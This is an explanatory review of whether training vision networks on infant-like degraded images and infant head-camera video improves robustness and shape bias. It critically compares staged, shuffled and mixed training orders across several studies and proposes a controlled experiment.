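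The length of the schedule is harder to reconcile with human development. The original hypothesis concerned the first months of life, and Huber and colleagues concluded that human robustness is essentially in place by age five. S reaches that age after 60 of its 300 epochs, so the remaining four-fifths of its training simulates years in which people's robustness barely changes. If Maurer is right that contrast sensitivity becomes adult-like at around age seven, the contrast filter in B should switch off after about 42 epochs, much earlier than it does with the current curve, which keeps rising into early adulthood.

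A shorter schedule would test the developmental claim more directly. Researchers could apply the filters only up to a simulated age of two or five, then train on clear pictures for the rest of the run. If shape bias and accuracy on damaged pictures stayed high, the early period would be enough, as the hypothesis requires. If they declined, the benefit would depend on filtering pictures long after the age at which children are robust. Lu and colleagues found a higher shape bias with the chronological order than with a shuffled control, but that comparison covered the whole 25-year schedule.

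Whether the schedule resembles childhood matters less to engineers. The filters are a step before training, so engineers can add them to an existing network without changing its design, and the researchers have released their code. The same training improved accuracy under weak adversarial attacks. The main practical questions are whether P's gain in ordinary accuracy is repeatable and whether the diet helps networks that already train on much larger and more varied picture collections. The largest training set had 1.5 million pictures, and the researchers did not apply the diet to any of the large multimodal models in their comparisons.

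Vision based on shape may also develop without degraded pictures. In *Computational origins of shape perception*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2025) trained transformers on the visual experience of simulated agents moving through a world. The models relied first on color and later on shape. The researchers varied what the agents saw and traced the shift to seeing many views of the same object. An infant gets such views by moving around while its acuity, contrast sensitivity and color vision are improving, so a child's preference for shape could come from the many views, the gradual improvement in vision, or both.

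## Learning without labels from infant and object videos

Most experiments with infant-inspired training use labeled photographs. But an infant sees a continuous stream of images, and nobody names the object in each one. Some researchers have come closer to this by training networks on unlabeled video, including recordings from cameras on infants' heads. Unlike blurred photographs, head-camera video also shows what infants have in front of them.

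### What infants look at

In *A Developmental Approach to Machine Learning?*, Linda Smith and Lauren Slone describe how an infant's development changes the view from its head over two years. People are in view equally often throughout, but young babies mostly see faces close up, while one- and two-year-olds see more of other people's hands. Over 85% of the images with hands show them handling an object. Indiana University's *ModelVsBaby* adds that in the earliest months the view changes slowly and often contains ceilings and other large, stable structures. Sitting, reaching and crawling then bring faster changes and more objects.

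Infants also see the same few people and objects over and over. Three people account for about 80% of the faces they see in their first year, and a few objects make up most of what they see at mealtimes. In ImageNet, by contrast, the photographs in a category mostly show different objects.

Smith and Slone use these recordings to suggest another reason why children treated for cataracts have trouble with faces. A baby who has surgery at two to six months has missed much of the period when faces are close and frequent. Parents won't recreate that period later, because an older baby moves and plays differently. This is a version of the critical-period account in which the missing experience is frequent, close views of faces. It doesn't depend on whether the children's sight was too sharp when it began.

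### How a network learns from unlabeled video

In self-supervised learning, the training task comes from the images themselves. One common task hides part of a picture and has the network fill it in. Another relies on time. Two frames recorded moments apart usually show the same thing, so the network learns to describe them with similar lists of numbers. *Simulated Cortical Magnification Supports Self-Supervised Object Learning* (2025) gives the error formula for one such method:

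loss = −log [ exp(sim(z_i, z_j) / τ) / Σ_k exp(sim(z_i, z_k) / τ) ]

Here z_i and z_j are the network's descriptions of two frames that are close in time, and sim measures how similar two descriptions are, up to a maximum of 1. The sum runs over every frame in the batch except i. Reducing the loss makes the descriptions of neighboring frames more similar and those of other frames less similar. Without the second effect, the network could minimize the loss by giving every frame the same description.

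The temperature, τ, controls how strongly training keeps pushing apart frames that are already fairly distinct. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a frame's similarity is 0.8 to its neighbor and 0.4 to the only other frame in the batch. The fraction inside the brackets is 0.69 at τ = 0.5, which leaves a lot to correct, but 0.98 at τ = 0.1, which leaves almost nothing.

Researchers usually test the trained network with labeled images, holding its weights fixed and training a simple classifier, called a linear probe, on its descriptions of those images. *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child* (Orhan, Gupta and Lake, 2020) showed that general-purpose methods of this kind could learn high-level visual categories from head-camera recordings of three young children. The study pooled recordings from different ages, so its results don't show which months were the most useful.

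### Training on infants' videos in age order

In *Curriculum Learning with Infant Egocentric Videos* (2023), Sheybani, Hansaria and colleagues trained networks on infant video separated by age. They used about 40 hours of video from each of three groups, aged 2–4, 6–8 and 10–12 months, with nine or ten infants in each. Their main model was a video transformer that saw 16-frame clips with 90% of the content hidden and learned to fill in the hidden part. Training had three stages of 5,000 steps each, one per age group. One network went through the stages from youngest to oldest, and another went in reverse. A third trained on a random mix of ages, and a fourth on video from adults' head cameras followed by video from the two older infant groups.

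One of the tests used short YouTube videos of 101 actions, such as biking or playing the flute. The network matched each video to the most similar one, and the table shows how often the two had the same action. An untrained network scored 10.7%.

| Training videos | After stage 1 | After stage 2 | After stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Youngest to oldest | 19.3% | 22.3% | 24.2% |
| Oldest to youngest | 10.7% | 10.6% | 20.8% |
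| Random mix of ages | 12.5% | 17.3% | 22.8% |
| Adults, then older infants | 12.3% | 15.8% | 21.7% |

Age order gave the best result at every stage, and also on tests with everyday hand actions and rotating toys. The network in the second row was no better than an untrained one after 10,000 steps on older infants' videos. Its score then nearly doubled in 5,000 steps on the youngest infants' videos, ending slightly above what the age-ordered network scored after its first stage. The older infants' videos were evidently too hard for a network starting from random weights, but a network already trained on the youngest infants' videos could learn something from them.

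The advantage therefore looks like a faster start, which longer training could erase. Sheybani and colleagues found that order mattered less with longer training, and the final lead over the random mix was only 1.4 percentage points. The result also depended on the optimizer, the rule that turns errors into weight changes. With AdamW, which is often used for transformers, the youngest-first and oldest-first networks performed about equally well on the toy test.

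The researchers attribute the head start to slow, simple scenes. Twelve basic moving patterns reproduced 95% of the variation in the youngest group's video, compared with 33 for the oldest group. To test the explanation, the researchers trained on single frames to equalize the speed of change, and on frames in which about 6% of the pixels lay on an edge to equalize visual complexity. Each adjustment greatly reduced the gap between the two orders. Two other self-supervised methods, which compared frames 10 to 30 seconds apart, also favored age order, but by less.

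The cameras recorded ordinary video without a newborn's blur, so the benefit came from where young infants are and what they face, not from poor eyesight. This is still a case of starting small, because the early scenes are simple. Blurring the older infants' videos would remove many of their edges. If this gave a network the same head start, simple scenes and poor eyesight would each be able to produce the benefit. If it didn't, the content of early scenes would explain more of the benefit that the adaptive initial degradation hypothesis attributes to blur.

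A newer experiment found no benefit from age order. In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) used 132 hours of video from one child aged 9 to 30 months to train a network to predict a video frame from an earlier frame and a tenth of the new frame's patches. They trained one set of networks on a single pass through the clips in order of age, shuffling only within periods of five minutes, 30 minutes or a day. These networks followed motion, judged depth, separated objects and predicted simple physical events about as well as a network trained without the age order.

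The two results are compatible, because this child's recordings began at nine months, after the slow and simple period that helped in the 2023 experiment. The task was also different, and other self-supervised methods have performed much worse on infant video. Larger collections won't easily settle the matter. According to *EgoBabyVLM* (2026), the largest natural collection of infant head-camera video is BabyView, with more than 800 hours from 31 children aged 6 to 30 months. It lacks the first six months, which seem the most useful for starting a network's training.

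### Adding a baby's eyesight

Yusen Cai and colleagues at Nanyang Technological University combined unlabeled video with simulated infant sight in *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*, presented at a major computer vision conference in June 2026. Their training schedule, CATDiet, covers color, acuity and temporal continuity. Color and acuity each improve in five stages over 30 epochs.

| Stage | Color kept | Length (epochs) | Blur level (σ) | Length (epochs) |
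|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20–36% | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| 2 | 36–52% | 7 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 52–68% | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 68–84% | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 84–100% | 2 | 0 | 5 |

The images are 224 pixels wide, so σ = 4 corresponds to an acuity of about 20/270 on the scale that Lu and colleagues used, which is sharper than a newborn's. The first stage also keeps some color, which fits the finding that most newborns can tell red from gray. There is no contrast filter.

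Training applies continuity by making the network's descriptions of neighboring frames from the same video more similar. The main videos each circle a single object, and the researchers took ten frames from each, so neighboring views are about 36 degrees apart, a much bigger change than an infant sees from one moment to the next. Doubling the gap made no real difference, so the network seems to benefit from seeing an object from several sides, whether or not the change is smooth. Distorting a single frame to imitate other views worked much worse, cutting accuracy from 83.0% to 70.6%.

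Two frames from the same video in this dataset show the same object, so knowing that they share a video is also a strong hint. Training uses no category labels, but the person who filmed the object and kept it centered has already picked it out for the model.

Cai and colleagues used about 4,500 of these objects in 10 categories. They trained a ResNet on some of the objects, then tested it on clean and damaged images of the others. The mCE figures here are normalized against AlexNet.

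| Training | Accuracy on clean images | mCE |
|---|---|---|
| Color stages only | 68.5% | 84.8 |
| Acuity stages only | 55.8% | 86.9 |
| Continuity only | 60.9% | 86.2 |
| All three | 72.9% | 72.0 |

The combination is clearly better than any single part. In the color experiment, a network trained on unaltered full-color images had an mCE of 90.8. If that is a fair baseline for all three parts, their separate gains add up to 14.5 points, while using them together gains 18.8. The extra gain is harder to interpret because the temperature τ also differed. It fell from 0.5 to 0.1 during training for every version except continuity alone, which kept it at 0.1, so some of the combination's advantage over continuity alone could come from the temperature.

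The order of the stages seemed to matter, since shuffled and reversed versions did worse.

### The combined schedule on an infant's videos

CATDiet alone is a short schedule that ends soon after the images become sharp. For practical use, the researchers added 70 epochs of standard training, so that the infant stages take up the first 30% of the run. They kept the pull between neighboring frames throughout and called the result CombDiet. They chose the 30% share because it performed best in their search. In one test the share made little difference, with accuracies of 74.4% at 30%, 73.8% at 50% and 73.1% at 70%.

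Standard training for these methods already includes random blur and random loss of color. CombDiet is therefore an infant-like start followed by a kind of mixed training, like Raj and Gandhi's curriculum with replay. The standard networks it is compared with were also trained on degraded images.

The researchers trained on head-camera video from one child in SAYCam, a collection of recordings made when the children were 6 to 32 months old. They took two seconds of video from every two minutes, about 35,000 frames. The amount of blur depended on the training epoch, not the child's age, so the network trained on footage of a toddler's activities blurred to resemble a young infant's vision.

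They tried two self-supervised methods. SimCLR uses the pull and push described above, while DINO trains one copy of a network to match the output of a slowly changing second copy. In each pair of figures below, the first is for standard training and the second is for CombDiet, both averaged over three runs.

| Method and network | Infant images, accuracy | Damaged infant images, mCE | ImageNet, accuracy | Damaged ImageNet, mCE | Depth judgment, accuracy |
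|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, transformer | 48.8 → 54.5 | 86.9 → 79.0 | 63.2 → 63.7 | 77.0 → 71.5 | 64.4 → 72.5 |
| SimCLR, ResNet | 54.9 → 63.0 | 85.7 → 77.1 | 75.2 → 74.6 | 71.3 → 64.8 | 63.9 → 68.6 |
| DINO, transformer | 54.6 → 55.1 | 79.6 → 76.0 | 68.0 → 66.1 | 70.2 → 70.3 | 74.5 → 78.9 |
| DINO, ResNet | 52.6 → 59.9 | 91.8 → 80.4 | 74.9 → 75.9 | 77.4 → 66.7 | 64.1 → 66.9 |

CombDiet improved results on damaged infant images for all four networks, and clearly improved results on clean infant images for three. It made little difference on clean ImageNet photographs from 15 categories that also appear in the child's videos, except that the DINO transformer got worse. But three of the four networks became more robust on damaged ImageNet photographs, by 5.5 to 10.7 points. This is the most valuable result in the table, because neither the photographs nor most kinds of damage resemble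 anything in the infant stages.

The gains may be larger on infant images because the test frames come from the same child's recordings. A network that links nearby frames could become good at recognizing that child's own crib, couch and toys, which would not carry over to ImageNet.

It is also unclear how much the simulated eyesight contributed. The standard networks lacked both the infant stages and the pull between neighboring frames, so comparing against them cannot separate the two effects. The study did not include a network trained with standard augmentations and the pull between frames for all 100 epochs. If such a network matched CombDiet, engineers could keep the video and leave out the blur.

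Evidence about shape is weaker. CombDiet raised the DINO transformer's accuracy on black silhouettes from 51.1% to 62.2%, but lowered the SimCLR ResNet's from 54.4% to 41.1% and left the DINO ResNet's at 46.7%. The test covered only three categories, probably with ten pictures each, which would make the SimCLR ResNet's drop about four pictures. The researchers call the networks' shape biases human-like, but the highest was 45% and the others were below 30%. Their formula gives lower scores than the usual one because it counts images that any of the compared networks classified by shape or texture. Even so, these scores don't suggest a preference for shape near the human level.

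Results also varied by learning method when the researchers returned to object videos and increased the number of categories from 10 to 50. CombDiet cut the SimCLR ResNet's mCE from 84.0 to 70.3. With DINO, a ResNet's mCE barely changed (76.6 to 76.2), while its clean accuracy fell from 85.0% to 80.1% and its depth judgment from 76.3% to 69.0%. The researchers note that they designed CombDiet for videos of one large, central object, and that its value in cluttered scenes is an open question.

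### Parallels with monkeys and crawling babies

Cai and colleagues argue that CATDiet also makes a network develop like an animal. They tracked the network's total Fisher information, which Achille and colleagues had used to measure sensitivity to small weight changes. It rose quickly, peaked at about the fifth epoch and then declined, much as the density of synapses in a macaque's primary visual cortex rises and falls over its life. In a shuffled version, Fisher information only fell.

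In this comparison, gradual improvement in the images can't have caused the peak at the fifth epoch, because the first stage lasts ten epochs and every image still had the same heavy blur and faint color. Starting with uniformly degraded images might have caused it. The learning rate was also still rising, since it warmed up over the first ten epochs, but that alone wouldn't explain why the shuffled network's curve was different if both networks used the same warm-up.

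The pattern is also not special to infant-like training, since Achille and colleagues saw a similar rise and fall in networks trained on clear photographs from the start. The two curves also measure different things, because a monkey gains and loses synapses while the network has the same number of weights throughout. And there is no independent way to determine how many epochs equal a month of a monkey's life.

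The second parallel concerns the visual cliff, a classic experiment in which babies hesitate to crawl across glass above an apparent drop. The researchers rendered three views of a similar scene from a baby's height, each with a green arrow and a red ball, and tested whether two networks could tell which marker was closer. CATDiet's network was right all three times, but the shuffled version was not.

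Three pictures are far too few for this test. A network that guessed would get all three right one time in eight, and one that always gave the same answer would get them all right whenever that answer was correct in every view. The network also had supervised training, because its linear probe learned from labeled pictures with the same arrow and ball. The test did not measure crawling or hesitation. The researchers conclude that depth perception comes from experience and is not innate, but a network that starts with random weights can show only that depth perception can be learned, not what a baby is born with.

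The depth scores in the table are better evidence, since they come from a much larger set of rendered scenes, and all four networks trained on the infant's video improved. Seeing objects from several sides could explain that improvement just as well as early blur.

### Raising networks in simulated worlds

Researchers can't control what a baby sees in head-camera studies. Justin Wood's laboratory at Indiana University instead studies newly hatched chicks, which can grow up in a chamber where the only object is a picture on a screen. Chicks raised this way learn to recognize the object from new angles, but only if it moves slowly and smoothly, Smith and Slone report. The laboratory then builds the same chamber in a video game engine and trains networks on what a chick would see there. In *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, transformers trained on such views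 solved the same recognition tasks as the chicks.

The December 2025 study by Pandey and colleagues used this method and traced shape perception to seeing many views of an object. A simulated agent collected 80,000 images of one rotating object, and training pulled together the network's representations of frames within 300 milliseconds of each other. The researchers tested how the network grouped 16 new objects, made from four shapes in four colors. All but the smallest transformer shifted from grouping by color to grouping by shape.

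Restricting the agent's movements weakened this result, and shuffling the frames prevented it. Convolutional networks, which have some spatial structure built in, learned shape even with restricted movement, but they too failed with shuffled frames. Shuffling makes the network learn to treat unrelated views as similar. The result therefore shows that a network needs linked views of the same thing, but it doesn't test developmental order, or whether early views have to be simpler than later ones.

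Chance also played a part. One transformer learned shape even though its agent could not move toward or away from the object. When the researchers trained ten more like it, four learned shape, compared with nine out of ten whose agents could explore freely.

In a further experiment with video from adults' head cameras, the researchers added one augmentation at a time. Random grayscale and random color changes each led to grouping by shape, while blur had no benefit. This is only weak evidence against early blur, because the test pitted shape against color, and blurring a red object leaves it red. A test of shape against texture would be fairer.

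The color result more seriously challenges the idea that infants need to start without color. Pandey and colleagues replaced the augmentations with an artificial retina that registered color only in a small central area, roughly as human eyes do, and the networks still learned to group objects by shape. Networks with a larger color area did not. An adult eye therefore provides plenty of nearly colorless input, just as it provides blur away from the center of gaze, and a child who gains sight at age ten receives that input from the first day.

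Some of the visual system's organization may develop without sight. Before birth, waves of spontaneous activity sweep across the retina. *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds* (Pandey, Wood and Wood, 2026) trained transformers on simulated waves, using settings for chicks. Early layers became sensitive to edges and later ones to shape, and receptive fields grew larger with each layer. Experiments on early blur start from random weights, which are probably a poor model of a newborn's brain. If a baby's visual system already has this structure at birth, early blur accounts for less of its development.

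In *A Newborn Embodied Turing Test for Comparing Object Segmentation*, every real chick raised with one object on one background could recognize it on new backgrounds, but none of the artificial chicks could, whichever learning method they used. The artificial retinas in the 2025 study also stayed the same during training. Training with a retina that starts with a newborn's acuity and color vision and then matures would show whether a baby's visual limits add any benefit beyond those of an adult eye.

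## Does the order matter, or only the mix of images?

Adults still see some blurred and nearly colorless images, and engineers can give a network a similar mix by scattering degraded pictures at random through its training. If this made the network as robust as training in the human order does, with degraded images first, engineers could add some blur without copying how infant vision develops. The networks would then offer no support for the idea that babies benefit from seeing poorly first.

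In 2019, Katzhendler and Weinshall found that mixed training beat staged training on faces, and Yoshihara and colleagues later found the same with objects. Several newer studies report that the human order is better. Their reported advantage ranges from almost nothing to very large, partly because most of their controls changed something besides the order.

### How order affects a network

Suppose a network takes one training step on a batch of blurred pictures, A, and one on a batch of clear pictures, B. Each step moves the weights by the learning rate, η, times the slope of the error for that batch, g. If the slopes never changed, the order would make no difference, because the two moves would add up to the same total. But the first step changes the weights, which changes the slope that the second step follows. To a close approximation,

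(weights after A, then B) − (weights after B, then A) = η² · (H_B g_A − H_A g_B)

where H is the curvature, or how quickly a batch's slope changes as the weights move. Because η is small, η² is tiny, and swapping two neighboring batches hardly matters. *The Order Is The Message* (2026) points out that such effects add up when they push in the same direction for many steps. Staged training is an extreme case, since nearly every blurred batch comes before nearly every clear one.

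If blurred pictures move a single weight toward 0 and clear pictures move it toward 1, with each step covering 5% of the remaining distance, then 100 blurred steps followed by 100 clear ones leave the weight at 0.99. The reverse order leaves it at 0.01, and alternating the two kinds leaves it near 0.5. All three cases use the same pictures, but the most recent ones affect the weight most.

If the learning rate drops tenfold before the second hundred steps, the blurred-first weight ends at about 0.4 and the clear-first weight at about 0.6, so each stays closer to what it learned first. Real networks have millions of weights and can learn to handle both kinds of picture, but recent images still have an advantage, and a falling learning rate still preserves more of what the network learned from early ones. A comparison of two orders can come out either way, depending on which effect is stronger.

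### The controls compared

The table lists the main order controls. Lower is better for mCE, and higher is better for shape bias and accuracy. Only Cai and colleagues normalize the mCE, so the sizes of the differences can be compared only within a study.

| Study | Control | Measure | Control's result | Staged result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raj and Gandhi | A fifth of the pictures blurred throughout | mCE | 18.02 | 17.58 |
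| Raj and Gandhi | Blur first, then only clear pictures (no replay) | mCE | 23.52 | 17.58 |
| Raj and Gandhi | Clear first, then mostly blurred | mCE | 35.98 | 17.58 |
| Lu and colleagues | Simulated ages in random order | Shape bias | Lower (shown as a curve) | Higher |
| Cai and colleagues, color only | Color stages shuffled | mCE | 87.3 | 84.8 |
| Cai and colleagues, color only | Color stages reversed | mCE | 94.1 | 84.8 |
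| Sheybani and colleagues | Infants' ages mixed at random | Action matching | 22.8% | 24.2% |
| Sheybani and colleagues | Oldest infants first | Action matching | 20.8% | 24.2% |

Reversed training always does worst, but it is the least informative control. It usually ends on degraded images, so recency alone could explain the result. Sheybani and colleagues' reversed schedule is an exception, since none of its videos were blurred. Raj and Gandhi's reversed schedule also changed the mix of images. In their staged schedule, 160 of the 200 epochs are labeled clear, but in the reversed one, those 160 epochs use the strongest blur. A true reversal would have put 160 clear epochs first and the short blurred stages last. The reversed network had an error rate of 14.95% on clean images, compared with 6.63% for staged training, but this mainly shows that a network trained mostly on heavy blur is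 bad at recognizing sharp images.

### Early blur or late blur

Raj and Gandhi's most useful control blurred 20% of the pictures at σ = 2 throughout training. In the same set of tests, this constant blur lowered mCE by 6.58 points from standard training's 24.60, which is 94% of the curriculum's 7.02-point improvement. Its clean error, 6.18%, was also lower than the curriculum's. By the break-even formula used for blurred faces, the curriculum network makes fewer mistakes overall than the constant-blur network only if at least slightly more than half of the pictures are damaged.

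Raj and Gandhi take the remaining 0.44 points as evidence that an early lack of detail helps. This is weak evidence, since their two reported figures for the same curriculum differ by 1.2 points. The amount of blur also differs, with about 36% of the curriculum's images blurred, many of them mildly, compared with 20% in the control.

Another of their schedules is harder to reconcile with a benefit from early blur. It kept the blur at σ = 2 but gradually reduced the share of blurred pictures from high to low during training. Its mCE was 20.28, 2.26 points worse than constant blur.

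A related method does even worse. In *Curriculum by Smoothing* (2020), Samarth Sinha, Animesh Garg and Hugo Larochelle blurred the signals inside a network instead of the pictures, and reduced this blur as training went on. When Raj and Gandhi tested it, its mCE was 27.87, about three points worse than standard training. The method follows the developmental order, from coarse to fine, but the network never trains on blurred pictures. These schedules also differ in other ways, but together their results suggest that robustness to damaged pictures depends more on continuing to train on blurred pictures than on starting with them.

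The schedule without replay seems to support this, since its mCE was nearly six points worse than the full curriculum's. However, it also skipped the σ = 1 stage and blurred only a tenth of the pictures, so replay was not the only difference. Its clean error is also suspiciously high, at 20.21% after 180 epochs of clear pictures. Raj and Gandhi blame catastrophic forgetting, but forgetting blurred pictures should not make a network bad at the clear ones it has just trained on. Lasting harm from early blur is also an unconvincing explanation, because the blur lasted only 20 epochs and Achille and colleagues found severe damage only after 40 to 60. The run may have gone wrong, and it needs repeating before anyone uses it to estimate the value of replay. *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a review, provides better support for replay. It concludes that rehearsing even a small set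 of old examples reduces forgetting when a network learns a sequence of tasks.

### Shuffling the developmental visual diet

For their shuffled control, Lu and colleagues randomly assigned the acuity, contrast and color settings of their B schedule to training epochs. Over three runs of each version, the networks trained in chronological order gave more shape answers and fewer texture answers through the middle and later parts of training. Their shape bias was higher at every point after a simulated age of 20 months. Lu and colleagues plot the difference but don't report it as a number.

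Those curves can be compared fairly only at the end of training, when both networks have seen the same mix of images. Halfway through, the chronological network has seen only the more degraded half, while the shuffled one has seen a sample of everything. The chronological network is still ahead at the end, and recency can't easily explain its lead. Its last images were nearly clear, while the shuffled network was still seeing heavily filtered ones, so if filtered images raise shape bias, recency should have favored the shuffled network. This is the best evidence from labeled photographs that order matters.

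This result is evidence only about shape bias. Lu and colleagues did not test the shuffled network on damaged pictures or under adversarial attack, and they did not compare it directly with standard training. The shuffled network may well have a much higher shape bias than the standard network, in which case the filtered images would account for part of the improvement and their order for the rest. The images and their order could contribute to robustness in different proportions, as they did for Raj and Gandhi.

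Lu and colleagues also suggest a reason for the human order that is unrelated to how well a network learns. People have to act while they are still learning, whereas a network isn't used until its training is over, so it can train on poor images at any time. Poor sight does a baby little harm because its parents look after it, but an adult whose vision kept returning to a newborn's would be in danger. The blur could come first in human development because that is the safest time for it, even if a random order would teach the same things.

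### Shuffled stages in self-supervised learning

The largest order effects come from networks that learn without labels. In the color-only experiment in *Learning to See Through a Baby’s Eyes*, the mCE was 90.8 with full color throughout, 87.3 with the color stages shuffled, and 84.8 with the stages in the human order. The faded images thus account for 3.5 points of the improvement and their order for 2.5. Order accounts for a much larger share of the improvement here than in Raj and Gandhi's experiment.

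The combined schedule, CombDiet, allows a cleaner comparison because its staged and shuffled versions end on the same kind of images, so neither network has an advantage from recency. The shuffled version scrambles the infant stages within the first 30 epochs, and both versions then train for 70 epochs with standard augmentations. The table shows mCE after training on one child's head-camera video.

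| Method and network | Infant images: standard | Shuffled | Staged | ImageNet: standard | Shuffled | Staged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, transformer | 86.9 | 85.5 | 79.0 | 77.0 | 80.2 | 71.5 |
| SimCLR, ResNet | 85.7 | 86.4 | 77.1 | 71.3 | 73.2 | 64.8 |
| DINO, transformer | 79.6 | 81.0 | 76.0 | 70.2 | 77.5 | 70.3 |
| DINO, ResNet | 91.8 | 100.3 | 80.4 | 77.4 | 89.6 | 66.7 |

The staged networks beat the shuffled ones by 5 to 23 points, even after 70 epochs of similar training. Cai and colleagues conclude that the developmental order is critical and that disrupting it lowers a network's performance to the level of standard training.

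But the shuffled networks did worse than the standard ones in seven of the eight comparisons. If the human order only added a benefit, training on shuffled images should have been harmless or slightly helpful, as it was in the color experiment. Some shuffled runs clearly failed. When the researchers trained the DINO transformer on videos of 50 kinds of object, the staged and standard versions classified about 80% of clean images correctly, and the shuffled version only 16.8%. The shuffled network had barely learned anything, so the staged network's lead over it doesn't measure the value of the human order.

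The effect was smaller when training seemed to have gone well. On videos of 10 kinds of object, the SimCLR transformer had an mCE of 68.0 with staged training, 70.0 with shuffled and 67.8 with standard. The SimCLR ResNet clearly benefited from staged training, with an mCE of 58.5, compared with 62.9 for shuffled and 64.1 for standard.

The shuffled control may also differ from CombDiet in more than order. Cai and colleagues describe its second phase simply as standard training, so it is unclear whether that phase still pulled neighboring frames together, as CombDiet does throughout. With SimCLR, the temperature τ also fell in step with the infant stages. If the shuffled runs tied τ to the degradation of each image, it would have fluctuated instead. DINO used fixed temperatures and still showed a large gap, so temperature can't fully explain the difference.

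This control also tests a narrower claim than Raj and Gandhi's experiment does. Both versions of CombDiet put all of the infant-like images in the first 30 epochs and differ only in whether those images improve gradually. Their constant blur tests whether degraded images need to be concentrated early at all. Gradual improvement could therefore matter even if concentrating the degraded images early does not.

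### Why order may matter more without labels

A blurred photo of a dog is still labeled "dog", so training on labeled photographs keeps correcting the network toward the right answer whatever the image quality. In self-supervised learning, the training task comes from the images themselves, so degrading them changes what the network has to learn.

SimCLR, for example, has to match two views of the same object among many others. With full-color images, it can often do this by comparing colors, without learning anything about shape. In a staged run, the first images are too faint in color and too blurred in texture for this to work well, so the network has to use broad outlines. By the time color arrives, it already solves most of the matches and has little error left to push it toward comparing colors. A shuffled run includes colorful images from the first batch. This account fits Cai and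 colleagues' finding that the shuffled network's Fisher information fell from the beginning, which they interpret as premature convergence, meaning that the network settled on a solution too soon. Its accuracy at judging depth also leveled off early, at 61.5%.

Shuffling can create a shortcut of its own. A staged batch has nearly uniform blur, while a shuffled batch contains every level. If the two views of an object share a blur level, the network can find the match partly by checking which images are equally blurred. With acuity stages of 10, 6, 6, 3 and 5 epochs, two randomly chosen images have the same blur level only 23% of the time:

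(10² + 6² + 6² + 3² + 5²) / 30² = 0.23

Blur level alone would then rule out 77% of the wrong answers, and the staged network's advantage would come from its uniform batches rather than the human order. But if each view gets its own blur level, the network has to match sharp views with blurred ones, which should make it more robust. Researchers could check for the blur shortcut by testing how accurately a simple classifier can read the blur level from the network's descriptions. They could also shuffle whole batches, keeping the blur uniform within each one.

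DINO has a further reason to be sensitive to its early training. It learns to match the output of a slowly changing copy of itself, so a poor early solution becomes part of the target for later training. DINO has no labels or other outside signal that would eventually correct such a mistake. This may be why the worst failures occurred with DINO.

Self-supervised learning does not always depend on order. Aw and colleagues found that age order made almost no difference to a network that learned to predict video frames. This task required the network to fill in the details of a scene, which may allow fewer shortcuts than matching does.

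### What other research on training order has found

Researchers have studied training order for decades under the name curriculum learning. In *Curriculum Learning* (2009), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues trained a network to classify triangles, ellipses and rectangles. It made fewer errors when it began with only the regular versions (equilateral triangles, circles and squares). A network trained on all the shapes together from the start did worse, so the extra examples did not explain the benefit.

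Later work found that this result does not hold widely. *When Do Curricula Work?* (Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur, 2021) compared thousands of easy-to-hard, hard-to-easy and random orderings. On standard image benchmarks, random orders did as well as the others or better. Starting with easy examples helped when training time was short or many labels were wrong. Sheybani and colleagues' results fit this, since the advantage of starting with data from the youngest infants shrank with longer training.

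Results from other fields since 2025 are just as mixed. In *Learning to Predict Chaos* (2025), a network learned to forecast chaotic systems best when it started with the least chaotic ones. A random mix was slower and ended up less accurate, and the reverse order was worst. In *Statistical Properties of the King Wen Sequence* (2026), a small language model did worst when trained from easy to hard. Its error was 1.632 bits per byte in that order, 1.627 from hard to easy and 1.614 with random batches, although the study reordered small batches only within groups of 64.

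Order may also make training more reliable without improving the best result. *Similarity-Guided Curriculum Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Neural Architecture Synthesis* (2026) describes a language model trained in five steps to design neural networks. With the steps in random order, its best scores matched or beat those from the planned order at three of the five steps. The study concludes that the curriculum mainly made training more reliable. Cai and colleagues' staged networks likewise avoided the failures that some of the shuffled networks had.

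These findings are hard to compare with infant-inspired training because blurred images are not clearly easier than sharp ones. Infants "start small" in the sense that blurred images contain less information, but Raj and Gandhi point out that these images are harder to classify. By the usual measure of difficulty, training that starts with blur goes from hard to easy, so evidence for starting with easy examples does not necessarily support it. They contrast this with aligning medical scans, where blur does make the task easier and other researchers have used it as a conventional curriculum. Not every image curriculum helps, either. Cai and colleagues tested two existing methods, one that adapts its augmentations as training proceeds and one that uses stronger augmentations for deeper layers of the network. Both did worse than standard self-supervised training, though their designers had intended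 them for other tasks.

In *Time Matters in Regularizing Deep Networks* (2019), Golatkar, Achille and Soatto applied random augmentations during only part of training. Using them early and then stopping gave nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test pictures as using them throughout, while adding them only after the early period gave almost no benefit. This shows that early training can have a lasting effect on how well a network generalizes. It does not conflict with the evidence for continued blur, because the study measured accuracy on ordinary pictures, not blurred ones. A network may continue to generalize well after early augmentation stops but lose its tolerance of a particular kind of image damage.

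### An experiment that separates order from mix

A decisive experiment would train every network on the same copies of the same pictures, with the same amount of degradation, and vary only the timing of each copy. It would also give most of the networks an identical final phase, so that none of them had an advantage from what it saw last. One version could train the networks for 200 epochs.

| Schedule | Epochs 1–60 | Epochs 61–200 |
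|---|---|---|
| Staged | Degraded images that gradually improve | Clear |
| Reversed | The same images, gradually worsening | Clear |
| Shuffled | The same images, with whole batches in random order | Clear |
| Spread | Degraded and clear images mixed | The same mixture |
| Standard | Clear | Clear |

The spread schedule would use the same number of degraded images as the staged one but distribute them over the whole run. It can't end with only clear images, as the staged schedule does, because it tests the timing of the degraded images. The standard schedule includes 60 more epochs of clear images than the staged one, so researchers should also run a 140-epoch version of it to check whether the extra training explains any difference in clean accuracy.

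The learning rate should stay constant for the first 60 epochs, then follow the same decline in every run. Otherwise, the images that come first have an advantage. Researchers should also clear the optimizer's memory at epoch 61, because most optimizers keep a running average of recent updates, which carries some influence from one batch to the next. *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise* (2026) cites measurements in which this memory amplified the effects of order and resetting it largely removed them. Sheybani and colleagues also saw the advantage of age order disappear on one test when they changed the optimizer.

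Small differences would need many runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference d between two schedules at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need roughly

runs per schedule = 16 · (s / d)²

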